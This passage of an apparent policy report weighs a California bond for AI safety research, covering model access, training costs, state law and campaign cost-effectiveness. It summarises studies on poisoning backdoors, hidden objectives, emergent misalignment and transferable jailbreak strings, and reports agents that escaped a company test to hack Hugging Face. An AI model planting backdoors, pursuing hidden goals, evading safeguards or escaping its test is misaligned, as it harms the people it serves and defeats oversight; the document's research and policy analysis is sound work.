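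Sponsors could save the most time by preparing before the vote. CIRM approved its first awards only four months after its first call for applications. A campaign could pay a few researchers during 2028 to draft a similar call for training grants and identify reviewers without ties to AI companies. If the board issued the call in January 2029 and the state had a loan ready, the institute could pay its first grants in about May, six months after the vote instead of 17. Research grants would take longer, since CIRM's later process took eight or nine months from preliminary application to award.

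## What state-funded researchers could study without owning the models

The companies that own the most capable AI models sell the models' answers and keep almost everything else private. Researchers with state grants could still do much of the useful work, because anyone can download open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by about four months. They would have little chance of examining the internals of the newest models, and a spending measure probably couldn't force companies to let them.

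### Four levels of access

Researchers can test whether an AI agent obeys a rule just by watching what it does, but to find out why it broke the rule, they usually need white-box access to the model's parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer.

| What the researcher needs | Example question | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | How often does an agent exceed its permissions? | Anyone who pays to use the model |
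| White-box access to an open-weight model | Which internal activity gives away a hidden fault? | Anyone with enough computing power |
| White-box access to a frontier model | Does the newest model have such a fault? | Company staff and the few outsiders they admit |
| The ability to train large models | Can developers prevent the fault by changing the training data? | Companies and a few well-funded laboratories |

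In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compared open-weight and closed models using only their answers. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since January, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. A team at any state university could do this kind of study with paid accounts. But a company can change or withdraw a model during the study, or block the dangerous requests that a safety tester needs to make.

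For *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues needed access to a model's internals, so they used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which they could study without anyone's permission. They trained it further on bad medical advice, after which it also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. By comparing its activations during harmful and harmless answers, they found a pattern associated with the harmful ones. When they removed that pattern from other versions of the model, which had learned from different bad examples, most of the harmful behaviour disappeared.

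Anthropic has done similar work on its own models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing a flawed automated grader instead of the user. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that saw only answers failed. That team may have been unlucky, but its failure suggests that a programme relying on answers alone could miss hidden goals.

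Some questions require training a model from scratch. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The team included staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, and few universities could have paid for the experiment alone.

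The three example grants described at the start need only the two easiest levels of access. Researchers could test an agent on a simulated company network by paying to query it. They could use open-weight models to study hidden faults, as well as safeguards that survive further training. With this access, they could not study a model that a company is still training or has not released. The agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a company's own test.

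### What the bond could afford to train

The cost of training depends mainly on the number of calculations. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for two models and assumes that a rented chip performs 500 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour.

| Training run | Operations | Approximate cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $6 million |
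| The threshold for a frontier model in California law | 10^26 | $110 million |
| Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $560 million |

Epoch labels its Grok 4 figure speculative, and all three costs exclude salaries, data and failed attempts. Including these could multiply the total several times. Even so, a programme with $300 million a year could train models on the scale of Kimi K2.5. Reproducing Grok 4 would take nearly two years of its budget, and Grok 4 would be about five years old when the institute opened.

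A sensible institute would train many small models and a few medium-sized ones, and leave the largest to companies, because trying to keep up with the frontier would be a poor use of its money. Training its own models would let it study how training causes faults, which researchers can't learn by downloading a finished model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag varies a good deal around the four-month average. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch AI previously put the average lag at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

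In some areas that matter for safety, the lag is longer. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months on cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Most state-funded studies of AI hacking would therefore use models noticeably worse at hacking than the ones that worry the public.

The index may also understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and estimated that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. That would turn a four-month gap into seven or eight months. However, the analysis warns that people who run private tests on Chinese models may rent them from other companies whose versions perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap.

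Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, estimates that the gap between open and closed models on Epoch's index has been three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. It also criticises Epoch and the American government's testing centre for using simple set-ups. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools, so a simple test may not show what either kind of model can do in practice.

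A slow research project would add more delay than any of these corrections. If a team starts with the best open-weight model, which is four months behind, and publishes 18 months later without switching models, its findings would describe a model 22 months behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by early December its latest model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*.

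The institute could reduce this problem by holding back a tenth of each grant until the team had repeated its main experiment on the best open-weight model then available. For a grant of CPRIT's average size, the institute would hold back $165,000. This would give teams a reason to write test software that works on more than one model, which would also make it more useful to others.

### Whether findings carry over to newer models

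Developers build open-weight and closed models from similar components and train both first on huge quantities of text, then on feedback about their answers. The poisoning result held over a twentyfold range of model sizes, which is some reason to expect it in larger models too, though the largest one tested, at 13 billion parameters, is still small by current standards.

Attacks have also carried over from one model to another. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of characters that made the models ignore their safety training. The strings often worked on OpenAI's closed models as well, but almost never on Anthropic's model.

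Open-weight models are also worth studying for their own sake, because criminals can run them on private computers where no company can monitor their use. Research on safeguards that survive tampering would be useful even if none of it applied to closed models.

The sceptic's main argument is that some dangers appear only in more capable models. Researchers can't study how an agent hides a break-in if the agent isn't skilled enough to break in. Closed models also come with external safeguards, such as filters that block suspicious requests and software that monitors agents. Researchers who download an open-weight model don't get these safeguards, so they can't test whether they work.

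The leading open-weight models also come mostly from China. In Epoch's May data, Kimi K2.6 scored almost 11 points more than gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers use different training data from OpenAI and may train their models to behave differently, so a fault in one of their models is weak evidence that ChatGPT has it. Legislators might ask why California taxpayers were paying to examine Chinese software, though the campaign could reply that Californians use it too.

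Methods probably carry over to newer models better than measurements do. If a team finds that an inspection method catches 80 percent of hidden faults in Kimi K2.6, that percentage will soon be out of date. The method may still work on a newer model, but only someone with access to that model's internals can check. The value of much open-weight research would therefore depend on whether AI companies use it.

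### Ways into closed models

**Company programmes.** OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outside researchers free credits for using their models. The credits make research cheaper, but they give access only to the models' answers and can make researchers depend on the company they are studying. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

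A state grant could remove that dependence. A quarter of the illustrative measure's yearly budget would pay for more than 180 investigations as expensive as METR's.

A company could still close a state-funded researcher's account for sending dangerous requests. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to ban or sue people who test their models in good faith. California could help by exempting such testing from its computer crime law, though federal law would still apply.

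The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American one in 2024 that let it examine new models before release, and the British one has done similar tests. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the American government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at first so that officials could assess the model. Anthropic had received a similar request.

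University researchers can't simply share this access, because the agreements cover government staff and the companies' secrets. They might get access as partners on a joint study, as the Alan Turing Institute did in the poisoning research. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. State-funded researchers therefore can't check whether the federal tests are any good.

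**Embedded evaluators.** In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give them "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will test whether models, including some that OpenAI hasn't released, could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would notice.
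- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are being trained, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

This is the closest any outsiders have come to white-box access to OpenAI's frontier models, but the terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects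 the relationships to deepen.

A state institute could give grants to organisations like these, but it couldn't choose which ones OpenAI admits or easily protect them if they displeased the company. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. State money would ease that pressure only a little, because even well-funded evaluators would still need the company to give them access the next year.

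The institute should at least refuse to fund work that a company can suppress. Its contracts could require recipients to publish their findings after a fixed delay, perhaps the 90 days that computer security researchers commonly allow for fixing a fault before they announce it. Some companies would turn away evaluators who accepted this condition, and the institute would learn which companies did so.

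### What California law gives researchers

California's main law on frontier AI is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report he had commissioned. The law requires companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

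The law gives outside researchers access to company documents, with trade secrets redacted if the company chooses, but no right to examine a model. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, but these are exempt from public records requests. Researchers will get only an anonymised summary of the incidents each year, starting in 2027. A grant could pay someone to compare each company's published plan with its actual practice, which would help the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

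Drafters of a research measure should be careful about borrowing the law's definition of a frontier model, because a bond that limited grants to such models would exclude most of those whose internals researchers can study. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 17 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is also below that threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

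The same law set out the plan for CalCompute, the public cloud initiative that Newsom's panel wants to fund, and would place it within the University of California if possible. According to a California State Assembly analysis, CalCompute is meant to support AI research and safety testing. It would suit researchers who want to train their own models, but nobody has funded it.

The CalCompute section takes effect only when the state appropriates money for it "in a budget act, or other measure". A planning report was due by 1 January 2027, and the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed no such report in August 2026. Without an appropriation, the deadline may not bind anyone.

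An AI safety bond might count as the "other measure", although legislators usually mean a bill by that phrase. The drafters could settle the question by naming CalCompute in the text. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign, so he would probably support the idea.

Buying computers with bonds is awkward because chips become outdated in about five years, while the state would repay the debt over about 20. Renting avoids owning old machines, but Senate Bill 53 requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform". Bonds would be better suited to the building and its power supply, with the legislature paying for replacement chips from the yearly budget.

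### Auditors and the proposals of November 2026

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Senate Bill 813 requires the state to certify independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety, and The Next Web gives the deadline as 1 January 2028. Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law requires companies to use an auditor (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

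In November, Newsom's panel proposed requiring companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the licensed testers would need sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. The panel also suggested that state officials, rather than the companies, could assign testers.

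These proposals would give more outsiders access to frontier models than any current law does. But the access would go to licensed testers who report to regulators, and a professor who wanted to publish a study of hidden faults would still have no right to see the model. Testers and researchers need similar skills, so the bond could pay to train testers. If the state licensed ten organisations and each needed 30 specialists, they would have to recruit 300 people, and AI companies pay better.

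The proposals are not yet law. Four legislators have drafted bills, and Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an order the following week to help agencies prepare for them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature takes office on 7 December, so any special session would probably be up to Becerra. He has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, a list that does not include access for researchers.

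### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his office says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions.

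A lawsuit can uncover documents that no research programme could obtain. Courts often keep them confidential, but a settlement can make them public. In the 1998 settlement with American states, tobacco companies agreed to put millions of internal documents online, and historians and health researchers have used them ever since. Bonta could ask for a similar release of records, such as those on the roughly 80 incidents that his office describes as a loss of control.

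The lawsuit could make voluntary access harder while it lasts, because OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to keep state-funded researchers away from the company's unreleased models. The institute could reassure companies somewhat by promising not to pass unpublished findings to the attorney general, but a court could still order it to hand them over.

### Federal efforts to override state law

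In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI (described in Government Technology). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a draft federal law that would override many of them.

Senate Bill 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. Federal law could also override any new state right of access to frontier models. A company that opposed the right could lobby Congress to cancel it in every state at once.

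A bond that only paid for grants would be much safer, since grants don't regulate anyone. Trump's order also told the drafters of the federal law to let states decide how their own governments buy and use AI. Federal law could still affect a research bond indirectly, for example by restricting the use of Chinese models at universities that receive federal money.

### California and states with no leading developer

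California hosts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Their managers live in the state, their staff often come from its universities, and moving a whole research operation would be costly and unpopular with employees.

Other states have less influence than California, but they still have some. Illinois and New York have passed laws similar to Senate Bill 53. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12, a California ballot measure that set conditions on pork sold in the state, including pork from farms elsewhere. By analogy, Massachusetts could set conditions on AI models sold there, even though it has no leading developer. A company might respond by withdrawing a product, which would be easier to do in Montana than in California, a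 state of 39 million people.

More than 30 states offer tax breaks to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI models run on. A state could grant the tax break only to companies that let its university researchers use some of the computing power at cost. This would help researchers train their own models, though it wouldn't give them access to a company's models. Companies could refuse the condition and forgo the tax break.

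Most of the research that a state bond could pay for could be done equally well in any state. A university in Montana can download Kimi K2.6 as easily as Berkeley can. A state with no AI industry would also have fewer reviewers with friends at AI companies, though it would probably have fewer reviewers who know the subject well.

### Whether a spending measure could require access

The answer depends on who would have to accept the condition.

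| Condition | Legal risk | Likely effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients must publish their methods | Low | None directly |
| Companies that take grants must open their models to researchers | Low | Small, because few would take the money |
| Companies that sell AI to the state must admit researchers | Moderate | Possibly large |
| All frontier developers must admit researchers | High | Large, if it survived in court |

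A state can generally attach terms to its funding if they relate to the funding's purpose. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars won't reveal its most valuable secret for a $1.65 million grant. Smaller developers might accept such terms, and several of them, working with universities, could provide a range of models that aren't available to download.

Purchasing gives the state more leverage because it is a large customer. Governor Newsom has begun to use that leverage through *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which asked officials to recommend contracting rules that would keep the state from doing business with companies that courts had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A ballot measure could similarly tell agencies to prefer AI suppliers that give access to state-funded researchers.

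Courts give states more freedom as customers than as regulators, but that freedom has limits. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was trying to punish them. A preference that covered only the models an agency was buying would be easier to defend than one that covered everything a supplier made. It would also help hospitals and schools learn more about the products they depend on.

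A requirement for all frontier developers would face challenges under the single-subject rule and federal law, and companies could also argue that the state was taking their trade secrets without paying. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in 2002, when Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies disclose their ingredients in a form the state could publish. Researchers who examined models on a company's premises and published only their findings would threaten its secrets less, but a lawsuit could still take years.

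The lawsuit would also put the money at risk. Drafters usually add a clause that keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. Such a clause would help if federal law overrode the access requirement, but not if the measure broke the single-subject rule. Even if the state won, the lawsuit could delay the first bond sale, as the challenges to CIRM did.

Advocates who want access to frontier models would do better to ask for it in the bills that legislators are preparing for 2027. The bills could let the state approve researchers to study the models under confidentiality rules, much as the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms. This provision would need no signatures and could take effect before a November 2028 vote, so the campaign could tell voters exactly what the researchers could see.

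## What one state's money would add, and whether the campaign is worth its cost

The illustrative measure would spend $300 million a year, about a sixth of what philanthropies expect to give to AI safety in 2026 and about 30 times the current budget of the federal government's AI testing centre. On rough assumptions, a $60 million campaign would produce the equivalent of $158 million in direct grants. That is a fair return for a sponsor, but the estimate depends on four uncertain numbers and leaves out the money taxpayers would have to repay.

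### Who pays for AI safety research now

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 13 funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from the charitable grants platform Manifund, together gave about $570 million in 2025 and were expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

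The British government has backed its AI Security Institute with £360 million (about $480 million), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In October 2026 it announced another £120 million for the institute, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets much less. Congress allocated it $10 million, according to a letter from members of the House, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST, which runs the centre, plans to increase the centre's budget to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026).

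AI companies also pay for outside research through a joint fund, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total at just over $10 million since late 2023.

| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2026, expected |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2026, Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 2026, target |
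| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 2026, main grant round |
| British AI Security Institute | $480 million, plus about $160 million | Backing by May 2026, plus October's addition |
| U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million | 2026 |
| AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund | Just over $10 million | Total since 2023 |
| Illustrative measure | $300 million | Each year from about 2030 |

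These figures measure different things. Manifund counts $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, $58 million more than the foundation's own figure, because it adds up every grant from two public funds. Some money appears twice in the $1.85 billion, since one funder often gives through another. The OpenAI Foundation's figure includes money for protection against biological attacks, and the foundation has not published a list of its grants.

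Other counts differ. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It traced only about $1 million in grants to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. That seems far too low, and probably reflects how its author labelled the grants.

The largest gap in the comparison is the companies' own spending on safety research, for which comparable figures don't appear to be public. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, thought that everyone working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded $12 billion last year, according to CNA. Assuming it spent 3 percent of that on safety research, the total would be $360 million, more than the whole state programme.

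The state would also be joining a fast-growing field. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes an estimate that total spending was about $9 million in 2017. If philanthropic giving doubled twice between 2026 and 2030, the state's $300 million would equal only 4 percent of it.

The growth depends heavily on the price of AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That money would go to all kinds of causes, but if 5 percent of it went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year.

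If AI shares crashed instead, donors might cut their giving by half while AI companies were cutting their safety teams. Bond money would then matter much more, because it would hold steady. A sponsor who expects a crash therefore has more reason to want a bond than one who expects a long boom.

### What $300 million a year would buy

The British institute pays staff other than senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Adding 50% for benefits, offices and support brings the cost of an experienced researcher to about $300,000 a year.

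If the state institute spent 7.5 percent of its money on administration, as CIRM is allowed to, and a quarter on computing and paid access to models, it could pay for about 675 researchers. At the chip rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, the $75 million for computing would keep about 4,300 chips running all year, or six for each researcher. The same money could instead train 12 models on the scale of Kimi K2.5, if every attempt worked.

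That is a large programme by the standards of independent research. The British institute has roughly 100 employees. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The state could fund eight organisations at Redwood's rate.

The state's contribution would look smaller beside what companies can offer. According to Manifund, the chip maker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years in October 2026. That is $50 million a year, or two-thirds of the state's computing budget.

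### Whether the field could absorb the money

Coefficient Giving's grant-makers say there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that their own work is limited mainly by staff time. The British institute also struggles to recruit, because AI companies offer some of the same people pay packages worth millions of dollars. A state that paid $195,000 would have the same difficulty, and most of the 675 researchers would have to come from outside the existing field.

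Most rejected applications are for small sums, so their number is weak evidence that a state institute would find enough projects to fund. In one 2026 round on the site grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications and funders paid for 33, at an average of about $30,000 each. At least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded, and 58 more grants of that size would have cost less than $2 million in total, which the illustrative measure would spend in about two days. A state institute would need many more large proposals than these rounds have attracted.

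Universities are the most likely source. Many professors of computer security or statistics have never applied to an AI safety foundation but know how to apply for a government grant. The federal government is trying this through AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness. *AI Forge* (2026), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, explains that industry neglects many national security problems because they lack immediate commercial uses. The program's latest awards are about $1.5 million each, close to CPRIT's average grant, so the number of good proposals it receives would help test whether California could find 180 a year.

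New researchers take time to train. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2030 would finish around 2035, by which time the state would have spent half its money. The institute could instead spend $100 million in its first year and raise that by $50 million a year until it reached $400 million. It would still spend $2.95 billion of the $3 billion within ten years, but more of the money would arrive late, a disadvantage if AI is advancing fast.

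### Why one state should pay for everyone's safety

If researchers in Berkeley found a reliable way to detect hidden faults in AI models, a hospital in Ohio could use it for free. Economists call such benefits spillovers, and spillovers are the usual reason for national governments to fund research. Californians are roughly one in nine Americans and one in 210 people worldwide. If the benefits were shared equally across the country, a $3 billion programme would have to produce about $26 billion in benefits for Californians to get back what they spent. If they were shared equally across the world, the figure would be about $630 billion.

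Californians have more at stake than their share of the population suggests, because the state hosts most of the leading AI companies and taxes the people who own and work for them. Suppose an AI disaster caused the industry to collapse and cut the General Fund, currently about $220 billion a year, by 10 percent for three years. The state would lose about $66 billion. A bond that cost $3.3 billion after inflation would pay for itself in protected revenue only if the research cut the chance of that disaster by at least five percentage points. That is a lot to expect from university grants, so protected revenue helps justify the bond but isn't enough on its own.

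Stem cell and cancer research have spillovers too, since doctors anywhere can use what CIRM's and CPRIT's grantees publish. Voters in both states renewed the funding anyway, so a measure can pass despite spillovers, though many of those voters hoped for treatments for their own families.

Voters sometimes knowingly pay to benefit other people. In November 2019, 70 percent of voters in Zurich approved a measure that raised the city's foreign aid by about $5 million a year and tied it to scientific evidence of cost-effectiveness. That came to about $13 a year for each of the city's 400,000 citizens, while the illustrative bond would cost each Californian about $5 a year. The campaign first proposed raising aid to $87 million a year but accepted the smaller amount after a negative response.

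A state programme might also lead other governments to pay their share. The best evidence for this is the British institute, which became a model for other countries within three years. Australia, for example, opened its own centre after an official from the institute visited. California's programme would be far larger than the federal centre. That could embarrass Congress into spending more, but it could equally give Congress an excuse to spend nothing.

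### Replacing private money, or speeding up AI

If a foundation learned in 2029 that California would fund university research on inspecting models, it could stop funding that work itself, and safety research would gain less than the full $300 million a year. Safety research would lose all of the foundation's money if that money went to another cause, but less if it went to work the state can't easily fund, such as policy advocacy or fast grants to individuals. AI companies might also cut their own research on faults that state-funded teams were studying.

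Public money can also attract private money. The British institute's Alignment Project pools more than £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered up to £200 million of model credits to Britain's new biosecurity initiative. A California institute could require outside partners to match some grants. But if those partners were AI companies, the researchers would lose some of the independence that justifies using public money.

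Safety research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from researchers worried about safety, and it made chatbots much more useful and profitable. Better ways to make agents reliable would help companies sell more agents. Many students trained with state grants would also work for those companies, and some would build more powerful systems.

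The money itself would hardly speed up AI. If a third of the state's yearly grants ended up advancing capabilities, that would be $100 million, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's expenses last year. A single influential idea from the funded research could speed up AI more than the money would. Reviewers could reduce this risk by favouring tests, monitoring and safeguards for open-weight models over general improvements in reliability, though the two are often hard to tell apart.

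### A cost-effectiveness estimate

A sponsor with $60 million could give it directly to researchers or spend it on a ballot campaign. The campaign costs more than the $40 million suggested earlier because the estimate allows for lawyers, polling and a stronger opposition. To compare the two uses, multiply four numbers:

expected useful funding = chance of success × size of the fund × share that is truly additional × value of a state-granted dollar relative to a direct grant

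Every input here is illustrative. The chance of success is 35 percent, the historical pass rate for initiatives that reach California's ballot, and the fund is $3 billion. Half of the money is additional, meaning nobody else would have provided it. A state-granted dollar is worth 30 cents of a direct grant because it arrives later, partly pays for administration and goes through a more cautious review.

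0.35 × $3 billion × 0.5 × 0.3 = about $158 million

The campaign would therefore produce about $2.60 of useful funding for each dollar spent. If success were certain, the fund would be worth $450 million in direct grants, so the campaign breaks even at a 13 percent chance of success ($60 million divided by $450 million). The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Lower value | Higher value | Break-even value |
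|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 35% | 15% gives $68 million | 55% gives $248 million | 13% |
| Size of the fund | $3 billion | $1 billion gives $53 million | $5 billion gives $263 million | $1.1 billion |
| Additional share | 50% | 20% gives $63 million | 80% gives $252 million | 19% |
| Value of a state-granted dollar | 30 cents | 10 cents gives $53 million | 70 cents gives $368 million | 11 cents |

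The campaign is more likely to be worth its cost if only one estimate is disappointing than if several are. If the chance of success is 25 percent, 30 percent of the money is additional and each additional dollar is worth 20 cents, the expected funding is only $45 million, and the sponsor should make direct grants instead.

The value of a state-granted dollar is probably the hardest of the four to estimate. Coefficient Giving thinks money received today is worth more to an organisation than money that arrives in two years, because hiring and planning take time. The foundation recently approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation about it, while CIRM took 17 months after the vote to pay its first grants.

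Suppose the state spends $300 million a year from mid-2030 to mid-2039, and the alternative is a direct grant in mid-2027. Counting only the effect of delay, if research loses 5 percent of its value with each year it is delayed, the average dollar the state grants is worth 69 cents. At 16 percent a year, it is worth about 30 cents, and at 50 percent, less than 3 cents. At 50 percent, the campaign would produce about $13 million of useful funding for its $60 million, so someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 should not pay for it.

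A sponsor can get more expected funding per dollar by dropping the campaign if early polling is bad. Suppose a poll in 2027 has an even chance of going well, and that the measure's chance of success is 60 percent after a good poll and 10 percent after a bad one. The overall chance is still 35 percent if the sponsor goes ahead either way. If the sponsor went ahead only after a good poll, the expected funding would fall to $135 million and the expected cost to about $30 million plus the price of the poll. Each dollar spent would then produce more than $4 of useful funding on average.

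### What Rethink Priorities was unsure about

In January 2020 Peter Hurford and Jason Schukraft published *Intervention profile: ballot initiatives*, a study for Rethink Priorities, an effective altruism research organisation. It examined whether donors interested in the movement should pay for initiative campaigns. They found initiatives promising because sponsors control the text and the threat of a vote can push legislators to act, but they did not claim that initiatives are cost-effective.

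They thought the cost of a campaign was hard to predict. Supporters of the typical statewide initiative in 2018 raised about $3.8 million, but supporters of a Florida measure on felons' voting rights raised over $25 million. A Denver campaign to decriminalise psilocybin mushrooms spent only $47,000. In Washington State, supporters of a carbon tax raised over $16 million, their opponents spent $31.5 million, and the tax lost. If opposition raised the cost of an AI safety campaign to $100 million, the chance of success needed to break even would rise from 13 to 22 percent.

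The study's record of research measures includes a 2012 defeat in California, where voters narrowly rejected a tobacco tax that would have funded cancer research. Cancer research has far more natural supporters than AI safety, so the loss is a reason to be cautious about the 35 percent figure. A bond, however, would avoid a fight with a taxed industry.

Lawsuits can also reduce the value of a win. Rethink Priorities counted 97 lawsuits over ballot language for the 403 statewide initiatives that qualified from 2008 to 2018. In 27 cases, proponents ended up with wording they didn't want, and in five the measure came off the ballot. Challenges after the vote can last longer. The last lawsuit over the rules that followed California's 2008 measure on caged farm animals ended in January 2019.

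Of the 97 initiatives approved from 2010 to 2018, legislatures later repealed or amended 11 against their supporters' wishes. A sponsor who chose Massachusetts for its cheaper petition would face a higher risk of this than one in California, because Massachusetts legislators can change an initiative statute at any time.

Hurford and Schukraft also worried about backlash. A defeat can show that a cause lacks public support and embolden its opponents, while a victory can lead them to spend far more the next time. If a failed AI safety bond did $50 million of damage, for example by persuading legislators not to fund the field, a 65 percent chance of defeat would add an expected cost of about $33 million, a third of the campaign's apparent gain of $98 million. Hurford and Schukraft suggest that modest campaigns may be a better bet than ambitious ones, which would favour a smaller bond if its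 chance of winning were high enough to make up for the smaller sum.

It was also unclear whether a ballot campaign would be a better use of money than lobbying. Suppose $2 million of lobbying had a 20 percent chance of winning a one-time $50 million appropriation by 2028. If half the money were additional and each dollar were worth 60 cents because it arrived sooner, the lobbying would produce $3 million of useful funding, or $1.50 per dollar spent. At a 35 percent chance, it would match the ballot campaign's $2.60. A sponsor who thought legislators were that likely to approve the money could therefore expect a similar return while spending far less, though only for a one-time grant.

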